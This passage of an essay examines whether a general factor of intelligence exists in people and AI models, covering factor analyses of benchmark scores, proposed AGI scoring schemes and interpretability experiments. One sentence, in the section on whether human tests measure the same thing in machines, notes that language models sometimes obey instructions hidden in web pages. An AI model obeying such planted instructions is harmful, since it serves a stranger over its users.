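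Shalizi simulated a more irregular version with 1,000 people, eleven tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Some tests used over 800 abilities and others fewer than 250. A single factor described 48 per cent of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough to explain them. That percentage was unusually high, but the average over a thousand repetitions, 29 per cent, was still close to what he considers typical of real intelligence tests.

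Abilities might also correlate because they help each other to develop, a theory that the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues call mutualism. A child who reads well learns more words, and a child who knows more words finds reading easier. In a simple version, K₁ and K₂ are the levels that two abilities would reach separately, and each ability also gains a fraction m of the other's final level:

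x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

If K₁ and K₂ are independent and equally variable, the final abilities x₁ and x₂ correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.3, this is about 0.55. A psychologist who tested only adults would find a strong correlation and might look for a common cause, although the two abilities were independent at the start.

These explanations have different implications for building a machine with a high g. If one mechanism produces g, an engineer could improve every ability by improving that mechanism. Thomson's model has no such mechanism, and improving one of its thousand abilities would hardly affect any test. If the mutualism model is right, the engineer should pay attention to how abilities strengthen each other during learning.

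### What Dalliard's reply establishes

Shalizi suspects that intelligence tests correlate partly because psychologists reject new tests that don't correlate with the old ones. Dalliard has good evidence that this isn't the main reason. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson test regarded the general factor, g, as a statistical artefact, but it appeared in their test anyway. In a study of separated twins and their families, people took 42 tests from three batteries whose designers had different theories, and all 861 correlations between the tests were positive. A general factor also appeared in a set of tasks based on the work of Jean Piaget, who wanted to understand how children develop and had little interest in ranking them.

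So the correlations are a fact about people and not just about how psychologists choose tests. We can't infer their cause from this, because Thomson's model also predicts positive correlations between any tests that draw widely on the same pool of abilities.

Dalliard argues that if the model were right, different batteries should usually yield different general factors, whereas the factors from the three batteries in the twin study were statistically indistinguishable. But this doesn't follow from the version with 1,000 abilities. If we write ten more tests that each use a random 500 of the same abilities, they will correlate at about 0.5 with the original ten and with each other, so one factor will fit all twenty. Dalliard's evidence counts only against versions of the model in which different batteries draw on largely different abilities.

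The psychologist Arthur Jensen, whom Dalliard quotes, makes a better objection. Brain damage can destroy one ability and leave another intact, even when the two correlate strongly in the general population. In Thomson's model, two strongly correlated tests share many abilities, so damage that ruined performance on one should usually affect the other. Jensen compares the two abilities to electric motors that run off the same battery. Both slow down as the battery runs low, but breaking one doesn't affect the other. The battery represents some quality of the whole brain, such as how efficiently nerves conduct signals.

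Evidence from training also fits the battery better. Dalliard cites a review which found that working-memory training improved people for a while at what they practised but not at other things. If abilities overlapped or helped each other, we might expect some of the improvement to spread. A defender of mutualism could reply that a few weeks of practice as an adult are very different from fifteen years of growing up.

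Shalizi admits that Thomson's model is too tidy, because its scores pass the check for a single factor and scores from real intelligence tests fail it. He doesn't claim to have shown that there is no general mechanism. He argues that factor analysis gives no evidence about whether there is one, and compares it to a stopped clock, which may happen to show the right time.

For many purposes it doesn't matter whether g comes from one mechanism or a thousand. Dalliard points out that height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, yet we can still rank people by height. In one British study, g at age eleven explained about 59 per cent of the differences in mathematics results five years later. A school can use g to predict which pupils will need help. But anyone who expects to find g inside a brain, or to build it into a machine, needs evidence other than correlations.

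### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

Hendrycks and colleagues say little about g and rely mainly on the level below it. They derive ten abilities from the broad abilities of CHC theory and give each of them 10 per cent of an "AGI score". A score of 100 per cent means that a machine matches a well-educated adult throughout. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

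| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point improvement comes from seeing and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do. But even people can be generally intelligent without them. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood, would have lost nearly all of the 20 points for these two abilities, yet she graduated from university and wrote several books. So the list describes what a typical educated adult can do rather than the requirements for general intelligence.

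Machines with the same total score can also perform very differently. A machine can score 90 per cent by having nine perfect abilities and lacking a tenth, or by scoring 90 per cent on all ten. Suppose a job needs all ten abilities, and the chance of success is the product of their scores. The first machine never succeeds, while the second succeeds 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If a job needs only mathematics, the first machine always succeeds unless mathematics is the ability it lacks, and the second succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

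Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a machine with a total score of 90 per cent but no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", so they recommend reporting all ten scores and not just the total. The case of Henry Molaison suggests how serious this could be. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an IQ test, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

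Reynolds objects that equal weights treat memory as no more important than speed. If we gave long-term storage 30 per cent and divided the rest equally among the other nine abilities, GPT-5 would score 44 per cent instead of 57. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates CHC theory, which psychologists developed without machines in mind, from the later choices of tests, weights and pass mark. The century of research behind the theory supports its grouping of human abilities, but not the decision to give each one a weight of 10 per cent.

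We could also combine the scores with a rule that penalises gaps. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero, as it would for GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages over a range of rules, from lenient to strict, and GPT-5's score falls to about 24 per cent. Which rule is best depends on how far one ability can make up for another, and that varies from job to job.

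In August 2026, the website on which Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are both out of date. Newer models have done better on individual items. In a test from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must remember which boxes are left. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 out of 1 on a long version of the task, compared with 0.48 for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is evidence of better spatial working memory, but we can't convert it into an AGI score.

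In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of GPT-5's remaining gaps, and thought that only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. According to a later note on the article, newer models have made Khoja more confident in this forecast.

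### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychologists rely on evidence about people when they say that a test measures working memory. Suppose an examiner reads out eight digits and asks for them in reverse order. A person has to hold the digits in mind, but a language model that receives them as text can refer back to them while it answers, much like someone reading them backwards from a page. A perfect score shows that the model can reverse a list, but it doesn't necessarily reflect working memory, the ability that limits people on this test.

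Khoja and Hiscott give a clearer example from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out which shape is missing from a grid. Leading models did worse than most people when they were given the pictures. Their scores rose by 15 to 40 points when the same puzzles were described in words, which put them above most people. An engineer also found that models did much worse on enlarged versions of Chollet's grid puzzles, although the logic was the same. Their low scores on this "reasoning" test therefore seem to come largely from poor vision.

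A reasoning test that uses shapes also requires vision. Psychologists can usually ignore this because nearly everyone who takes the test sees the shapes clearly, so the differences between people's scores come mostly from reasoning. For a machine with poor vision and excellent reasoning, the same test mostly measures vision.

Because a factor appears only where test-takers differ, factor analysis also can't discover abilities that everyone shares. Almost every adult can tell the difference between an instruction from their employer and an instruction printed in a novel, so intelligence tests don't need to measure this. But language models sometimes obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. A machine could get full marks on a test of everything in which people differ and still lack an ability that nobody thought to test because everyone has it.

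A psychologist can also use a short reasoning test to estimate how somebody will do in subjects the test doesn't cover, because the correlations between human abilities are well known. We can't assume that the same correlations hold for machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without referring to the research on people, and whether machines have a general factor of their own is a separate question.

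### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also divide general intelligence into ten faculties, but they draw on experiments, brain imaging, patient studies and computer models as well as tests. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition each combine several of the others.

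Both lists have ten items, but they divide the mind differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat mathematics as a separate ability, while Burnell and colleagues count knowledge of it as part of memory. Burnell and colleagues also treat metacognition and attention as separate faculties, unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, and leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Two careful groups can study the same species and disagree about where to draw the lines, so we shouldn't expect either set of lines to be the only correct one for machines.

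Burnell and colleagues want their list to cover what a system can do, not how it does it, a distinction they take from Marr. Psychologists usually divide memory into short-term and long-term, but Burnell and colleagues regard these as mechanisms of the human brain that machines may not share. They instead ask how well a system can keep track of facts, events, skills and plans over time. By this standard, Hendrycks and colleagues build a feature of the human brain into their test by scoring short-term and long-term memory separately.

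They aren't always neutral about mechanism, though. They define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions, and add that automatic pattern matching typically wouldn't count. Suppose two machines give the same correct answers to a thousand logic problems, one by working through the steps and the other by recognising patterns. A list neutral about mechanism would have to give both machines the same score for reasoning.

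Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system by giving it many tasks for each faculty, using problems that its developers haven't seen. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

They suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. Few people would meet this standard. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one in eleven would. So a machine could fail this standard and still have a better profile than most people.

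### How much depends on the tools

A modern AI system usually combines a trained network with software that gives it instructions, stores its notes, and lets it search the internet or run programs. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because companies often don't disclose the parts and people will use them together anyway. They acknowledge the awkward implication that a person given a calculator would also become more intelligent. Some tests also stop measuring what they should. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They argue that the people a system is compared with should at least have the same tools.

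Such software can have a very large effect, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard software, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Software adapted to the model kept its earlier reasoning available and condensed long conversations. On the "low" setting, which limits how much the model reasons, it scored 17.5 per cent with the standard software and 98 per cent with the adapted software. On the "max" setting, it scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. The network was the same each time, so the difference probably comes mostly from how much of its earlier reasoning the model could access.

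Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about such help. They object to both search tools and long context windows because these workarounds can hide a missing ability. Testing a system with and without its tools would be more informative, since it would show how much the tools contribute. *MemGround* (2026) does this for memory. It uses games in which the player unlocks files and puts fragments of a story in order, and compares GPT-5.2 alone with GPT-5.2 plus either of two add-on memory programs.

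### Whether the human list could be complete for a superintelligence

Suppose psychologists agreed on a perfect list of human abilities. A superintelligence would have to do nearly everything people do with these abilities, so the list would set a minimum for what it can achieve.

A superintelligence might not need every ability on the list, however. Burnell and colleagues include attention, which people need because they can't process everything at once, and forgetting, which makes the remaining memories easier to store and find. A machine that could examine every part of a scene equally well would have little need to choose where to look, so a bad score on a test of selective attention might not matter.

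The list could also be too short. Burnell and colleagues think machines will probably have cognitive processes that people don't, and are certain that some new capabilities won't fit neatly into their ten faculties. They mention machines that perceive their surroundings with lasers or produce images directly. Language models also receive text without seeing or hearing it, which helps explain why they can understand a difficult essay and still misspell a word.

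More important additions may be abilities that no person has at all. A superintelligence that consists of a million copies might combine what all of them learned in a day. People can't merge their memories, so no human test measures this ability, and factor analysis of human test scores could not reveal it. We can think of this example because software is easy to copy, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

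The human list could be called complete in the sense that a patient person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation by hand, including every step of a superintelligence's program. By that standard, the much shorter list of what a Turing machine does is also complete: it reads a symbol, writes a symbol, moves along a tape and follows a fixed table of rules. But we usually want to know what a machine can do before a deadline, and this kind of completeness doesn't show that.

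Even for abilities that people have, these scales stop at the human level. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a machine couldn't score higher by proving theorems that no human mathematician could. The percentages proposed by Burnell and colleagues have the same limit, since a machine can't outperform more than 100 per cent of people. A superintelligence would therefore have the same profile as a machine slightly better than the best person at everything.

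### Why an incomplete list is still useful

These lists are more useful for refuting claims of general intelligence than for proving them. A machine that can't remember yesterday's conversation can't do everything people do. A perfect score is weaker evidence, because the list may omit an ability. Researchers also have yet to show how scores on the ten faculties relate to performance at real work, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge.

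Without a list of abilities, it is hard even to say what people disagree about. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines statements by the heads of two companies after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, and according to the society there is no generally accepted test. If Huang had said the model would score above 95 per cent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, others could have checked his claim.

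A list can also draw attention to weaknesses that impressive results would otherwise hide. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing might have led people to overlook its zero for long-term memory storage. The list is useful in this way even if the ten abilities don't correspond to ten mechanisms. Similarly, a doctor who asks a patient to walk, read a chart and touch their nose may discover that something is wrong without believing that each task has its own part of the brain.

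## What correlations between AI test scores show

When a company releases a new language model, it usually publishes a table in which the model beats its predecessors at mathematics, programming, science questions and other tasks. Google's table for Gemini 3 covered nineteen tests. Machine abilities seem to rise together, as human abilities do. One underlying ability could explain this, but so could developers working to improve all these skills at once.

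Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a world for each explanation. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models with many skills.

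Hospitals illustrate how a contingent world could produce strong correlations. A rich hospital can afford both good surgeons and good midwives, so hospitals with better surgery would tend to have better maternity care, even though learning to remove an appendix doesn't help anyone deliver a baby. As in Thomson's model of human intelligence, the correlations would be real even if no general ability produced them.

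AI has looked like both worlds at different times. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but couldn't do anything else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI analysed the scores behind its index of general capability, which combines thirty-nine tests. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance. All the tests had positive weights, and the larger weights were fairly similar, so the component is close to a plain average. But we would expect roughly the same result whether the tests measure one underlying ability or several correlated ones.

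### The component that tracks Claude

The two worlds differ more in what remains once we remove the first component. In a purely deep world, the rest should be noise.

Epoch AI found a second component that was on the borderline of what chance could produce. Models scored highly on it if they were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work but worse at understanding videos and solving the hardest mathematics problems. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

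Anthropic concentrated on models that write software and carry out long tasks, and these models didn't turn out to be also exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak partly because many scores were missing, and the analyst filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models, which can make patterns look more regular than they are. Poor vision, which lowers models' scores on picture puzzles, could also explain part of the component.

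The weakness in mathematics did not last either. The Claude models at the top of the list date from 2024 and 2025, and by November 2026 Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Anthropic may have worked specifically on mathematics, or Claude may have improved at mathematics because it improved generally.

We could learn more by training a model on one skill and measuring whether its other skills improve. Epoch AI points out that developers spend heavily on specialised training material, such as practice tasks for particular industries, which suggests that they don't expect general improvement to be enough. But training on this material might also improve other skills.

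Epoch AI also suggests finding an unusual test that no developer has prepared for and checking whether it correlates with the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes a picture-puzzle test that might qualify. Scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard tests. But the comparison covered at most ten models, so the true correlation could easily be 0.5, and the puzzles may again have measured visual perception.

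### Release dates

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Release dates can raise these correlations, just as age makes shoe size correlate with vocabulary among children. Some of the tests cover models from many different years. One includes both GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, which almost any test would rank in the same order.

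David Krakauer measured this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026), which covers 39 models and 14 tests. Many scores were missing, but 19 models had results on all five main tests. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance on these five tests. Release date alone explained 47 to 72 per cent of the variance on each test. If the tests had only release date in common, two tests for which it explained 50 per cent of the variance would correlate at √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5.

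Krakauer then subtracted the trend from each score, leaving only how far each model was above or below the trend for its date. All ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. So models that are unusually good for their date at one thing tend to be unusually good at others.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined newer models using a July 2026 copy of a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The data cover twelve tests and 421 configurations, each a model with a particular setting, such as how much it reasons. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve tests. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance, the variance that the tests share. After Zhu adjusted for release date, it accounted for 59.6 per cent.

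Before seeing the data, Zhu predicted a drop of at least 15 points. The observed drop was 14.9, so the prediction narrowly failed. More importantly, the 95 per cent interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice as large as Zhu found. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

Even a precise date-adjusted correlation would not show whether a single ability underlies the scores. Newer models have better data and training methods, so adjusting for release date removes the effect of real progress along with any coincidence. If a single underlying ability had been rising every year, the adjustment would remove much of its effect too. The correlations that remain would not prove that the ability exists either, because a company with more money than its rivals can release a model on the same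 day as theirs that is better at everything.

### Model size

A model's size raises a similar problem. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 openly available models on nineteen tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance, and a model's score on it was related to the model's size, measured by its number of weights. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

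Kearns concludes that the general factor is only a proxy for size, mainly because the largest factor accounted for only 41 per cent in a model that adjusted for size. But that model also rescaled the scores in a way that stretches differences near the top and bottom. When Kearns rescaled the scores without adjusting for size, the largest factor again accounted for 41 per cent. The rescaling, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have reduced the factor's share. Zhu had based the 15-point threshold on the fall from 72 to 41 per cent, and later acknowledged having misread it.

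Dependence on size also doesn't show that an ability is illusory. Engine size helps to predict a car's acceleration, top speed and ability to tow a caravan, but the engine's power is still real. A larger network might have more of one general ability, or it might have room for more separate abilities. A correlation with size is consistent with either possibility.

Kearns's 4,395 models also provide less evidence than 4,395 independent models would. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac kept only 591 of the 3,862 models they took from the same leaderboard, partly to remove redundant ones. Their general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, and model size explained about a quarter of the differences between models on that factor.

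### When one factor is enough but several predict better

Four of Zhu's tests imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking procedures. Zhu predicted that these "economic" tests would form a separate factor after the adjustment for date. This prediction failed too, because the rule Zhu had chosen in advance gave only one factor across all twelve tests.

The rule, called parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it holds more variance than we would expect in random data of the same size. Each test counts as one unit of variance, so twelve tests have a total of 12. Before the adjustment for date, Zhu's first component held 9.53 units, above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second held 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

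Zhu then hid the scores on one economic test at a time and predicted them from the other eleven tests. A plain average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81 per cent, a small improvement but one that chance would not easily produce.

These results can both be right. In a set of twelve tests, two programming tests might correlate at 0.95 while every other pair correlates at 0.8. The second component would hold only 0.32 units, so parallel analysis would find a single factor. But the average of the other eleven tests would explain 81 per cent of the variance in scores on one programming test, while the other programming test alone would explain 90 per cent. A pattern that matters to only two tests can be too small to count as a factor and still be very useful for predicting those two.

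Zhu suggests that 96 configurations may be too few for the structural test. Using more would lower the threshold, but never below 1, so a component of 0.91 would still fail. To pass, a second factor must account for more than one AI test's worth of variance, and useful differences can be smaller than that.

The predictive result doesn't show that economic work needs a special ability. Using several factors also improved predictions of the other eight tests on average, so the extra information isn't specific to the economic ones. The advantage appeared with methods that add up weighted scores, but methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with the average score. The tree methods were less accurate overall, which is a reason to give their results less weight.

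Zhu's results also show that a "dominant" factor isn't necessarily the best single number for predicting what a model can do. The first factor accounted for most of the common variance, but alone it explained only 11 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, far less than the plain average did.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the total variance in 156 models' scores on ten standard tests. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors, which they interpret as skills such as understanding long documents and answering specialist questions. An earlier study of 29 models, which Kearns summarises, found three: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension.

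| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | More variance than in random data | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | More variance than in random data | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | More variance than in random data | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | More variance than in random data | 5 |
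| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | More than one test's worth of variance, and 85% in total | 8 |

The number of factors found depends heavily on the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that each explained more variance than a single test contributes, and also wanted the factors together to explain at least 85 per cent of the total. If 60 models had random scores on 44 tests, well over a dozen components would meet the first criterion. Parallel analysis was designed to avoid counting such chance components.

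Even under the same rule, smaller factors can pass when more models are included. Kearns had so many models that random data would rarely produce a component above about 1.1 units, while Zhu's threshold for a second component was 1.57.

A factor can also appear only if several tests share something that the others lack. Maimon and colleagues' 44 tasks include summarising news, spotting paraphrases and making ethical judgements, so their analysis could have found many distinctions. Zhu left out the only test that used images because too few models had taken it, so Zhu's analysis could not have found a factor for vision.

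Factor analysis can also divide the same scores in different ways. Maimon and colleagues assume that their factors are uncorrelated, so an ability that contributes to every test can't appear as a correlation between factors, and the analysis has to spread it across them. Zhu let the factors correlate, and two of the three pairs had correlations of about 0.7 after the adjustment for date. Similarly, a tailor might describe customers equally well by their overall size and proportions or by separate measurements of the upper and lower body.

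Maimon and colleagues tested the stability of their result by removing 30 per cent of the models at random, and they still found all eight factors. When they used only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. This is good evidence that the eight factors reliably describe these models on these tests, but it doesn't show that a model has eight corresponding parts. The researchers say they aren't claiming that eight is the only correct number.

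### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a fall in the general factor. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four models released after that. The paper attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers stopped simply building larger networks and began to train models to reason at length and use tools.

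The figure of 64 per cent is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. The standardised scores of four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common. According to an appendix, parallel analysis isn't possible with so few models.

The evidence for a smaller fall is better. On five tests, the first component's share fell from 92 per cent in the first of these periods to 77 per cent in the second, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models, because release dates vary little within each period.

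But the share can also fall because the models become more equal in general ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and something specific to the test. At first, the variance of general ability is nine times that of the specific part, so the tests correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. With five tests, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = 92 per cent of the variance. Later, all the models are fairly good, and the variance of general ability is only three times that of the specific part. The correlation is then 0.75 and the share is 80 per cent, although no model has specialised and general ability contributes to each test as before.

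Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against each other once the general factor is accounted for. After removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. But we should expect this whether or not there are trade-offs. Removing a component that weights five tests almost equally is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, which forces the correlations between tests to average about −1/4.

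The exceptions were competition mathematics and graduate-level science, whose scores still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming, whose scores correlated at 0.53. This suggests two groups of related skills, although their exact boundaries are uncertain with only 19 models.

### What carries over to a superintelligence

Past correlations are a good reason to expect the next model to improve at most things if it is built with the same methods, similar data and a larger budget. They are much weaker evidence about a machine built differently. All these studies examined language models, which share much of their design and learn from overlapping collections of text. Adding AlphaGo, pocket calculators and chess programs to the sample would shrink many of the correlations, because each is excellent at one kind of task and cannot do the others.

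People and language models tend to do poorly on different tasks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, a small group of people solved about 43 per cent of reasoning puzzles made of letters and symbols, whereas people in an earlier study solved 81 per cent of similar puzzles made of pictures. Models generally did better with text than with pictures. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses across the tests as people. For the other eight, the correlation with the human pattern was close to zero or negative.

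A superintelligence would arrive differently in each world. In the deep world, a machine that far surpassed people at mathematics would probably surpass them at medicine, business and persuasion at about the same time. In the contingent world, it could be far ahead in some of these and behind in others until somebody paid to improve each one. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle would stop developers from improving every ability this way, given enough training data and money. The contingent world could therefore still produce a superintelligence, but a breakthrough in one field would be weaker evidence of when to expect the others.

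A general factor describes differences among many models, so it also isn't a component we could look for in the finished machine. Even in the deep world, the underlying difference might be how much data each model learned from.

Existing tests will also become less useful as machines improve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* treats a test as saturated once the leading models score above 90 per cent. If every model answers 98 or 99 of 100 questions correctly, the remaining differences may come from luck or mistakes in the answer key. Scores on two such tests could be uncorrelated even if the abilities behind them still rose together. Researchers then write harder tests, often choosing questions that current models get wrong, so a general factor calculated one year may not measure the same thing as one calculated a few years later.

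## Experiments that compare proposed parts with the inside of a network

Besides comparing test scores, researchers can record and change any number an artificial network computes. To test a proposed part, they identify it in the network's internal activity, change it, and check whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think that one piece of its activity holds the sum of the first two. We run it on 4 + 5 + 1, record that piece of activity, and paste it into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If we are right, the network should output 12, which is 9 + 3. If the activity actually holds the sum of the last two numbers, the network should output 7, which is 1 + 6. If the network doesn't use the activity at all, it will still output 6.

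Reading a part from a network's activity without changing it is weak evidence, because it doesn't show whether the network uses that part. Researchers usually read the activity with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from it, such as the sum of the input numbers. The sum might be present only as a by-product. The activity might also still contain the input numbers, so the probe could be adding them itself.

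Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah, both experienced researchers, made this mistake in 2019 when they thought that an image-recognition network was storing its car detector across a group of neurons that detect dogs, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that no later neuron uses that combination.

### What neuroscience methods find in a microprocessor

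These methods are hard to judge on a brain or a large network because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's games console. The 6502 fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers or combines them in an arithmetic unit. They used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of its transistors.

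"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checking whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Each transistor does a small job in something like an adding circuit, which one game may need while it starts up and another may not, so it would be a mistake to call one whose removal stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

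Removing a transistor shows whether a game needs it, but whether a game starts is too broad a test to show what the transistor does, since unplugging the console would also stop every game. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also suggest that someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to one region might be able to find an adder. Their results therefore count mainly against removing parts without a specific prediction, and less against testing a part already proposed.

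The chip's activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched on much more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly related to brightness. They suspect that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game. For example, if a game opens with a bright title screen, any transistor that is active during the title screen will seem to respond to brightness.

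Other methods were partly successful. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors with six components, some of the components followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. An analysis of which regions influence each other found, correctly, that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. None of the methods recovered the organisation taught to electrical engineering students, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

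A microprocessor is very different from a neural network, and the researchers watched it only while it started three games. People who study artificial networks can choose the inputs and design a task around the part they want to find.

### A proposed part that passed the test

Kenneth Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board, and it learned to predict legal moves. They proposed that it kept an internal record of the board. Using probes, they could read from its activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty or held a black or white disc.

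The researchers then altered the network's activity so that the probes would read one disc as having the opposite colour. If the network used this record, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board, and it did. Its predictions contained on average about 0.1 errors for the altered board, compared with about 2.7 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game.

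This is good evidence that the network uses something like a board to choose its moves, but it divided the discs differently from the researchers. The simplest probes were poor at telling black discs from white ones, so Li and colleagues used more complicated ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes work very well for identifying which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. The network predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to each, so it is convenient to divide the discs into "mine" and "theirs". We could have worked out from the rules of Othello that a good player needs information about the board, but not which of these divisions a network would use.

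### Several explanations of the same network

More than one explanation can pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true but not both. Another checks whether A is true without B, or B without A. The two algorithms always give the same answer.

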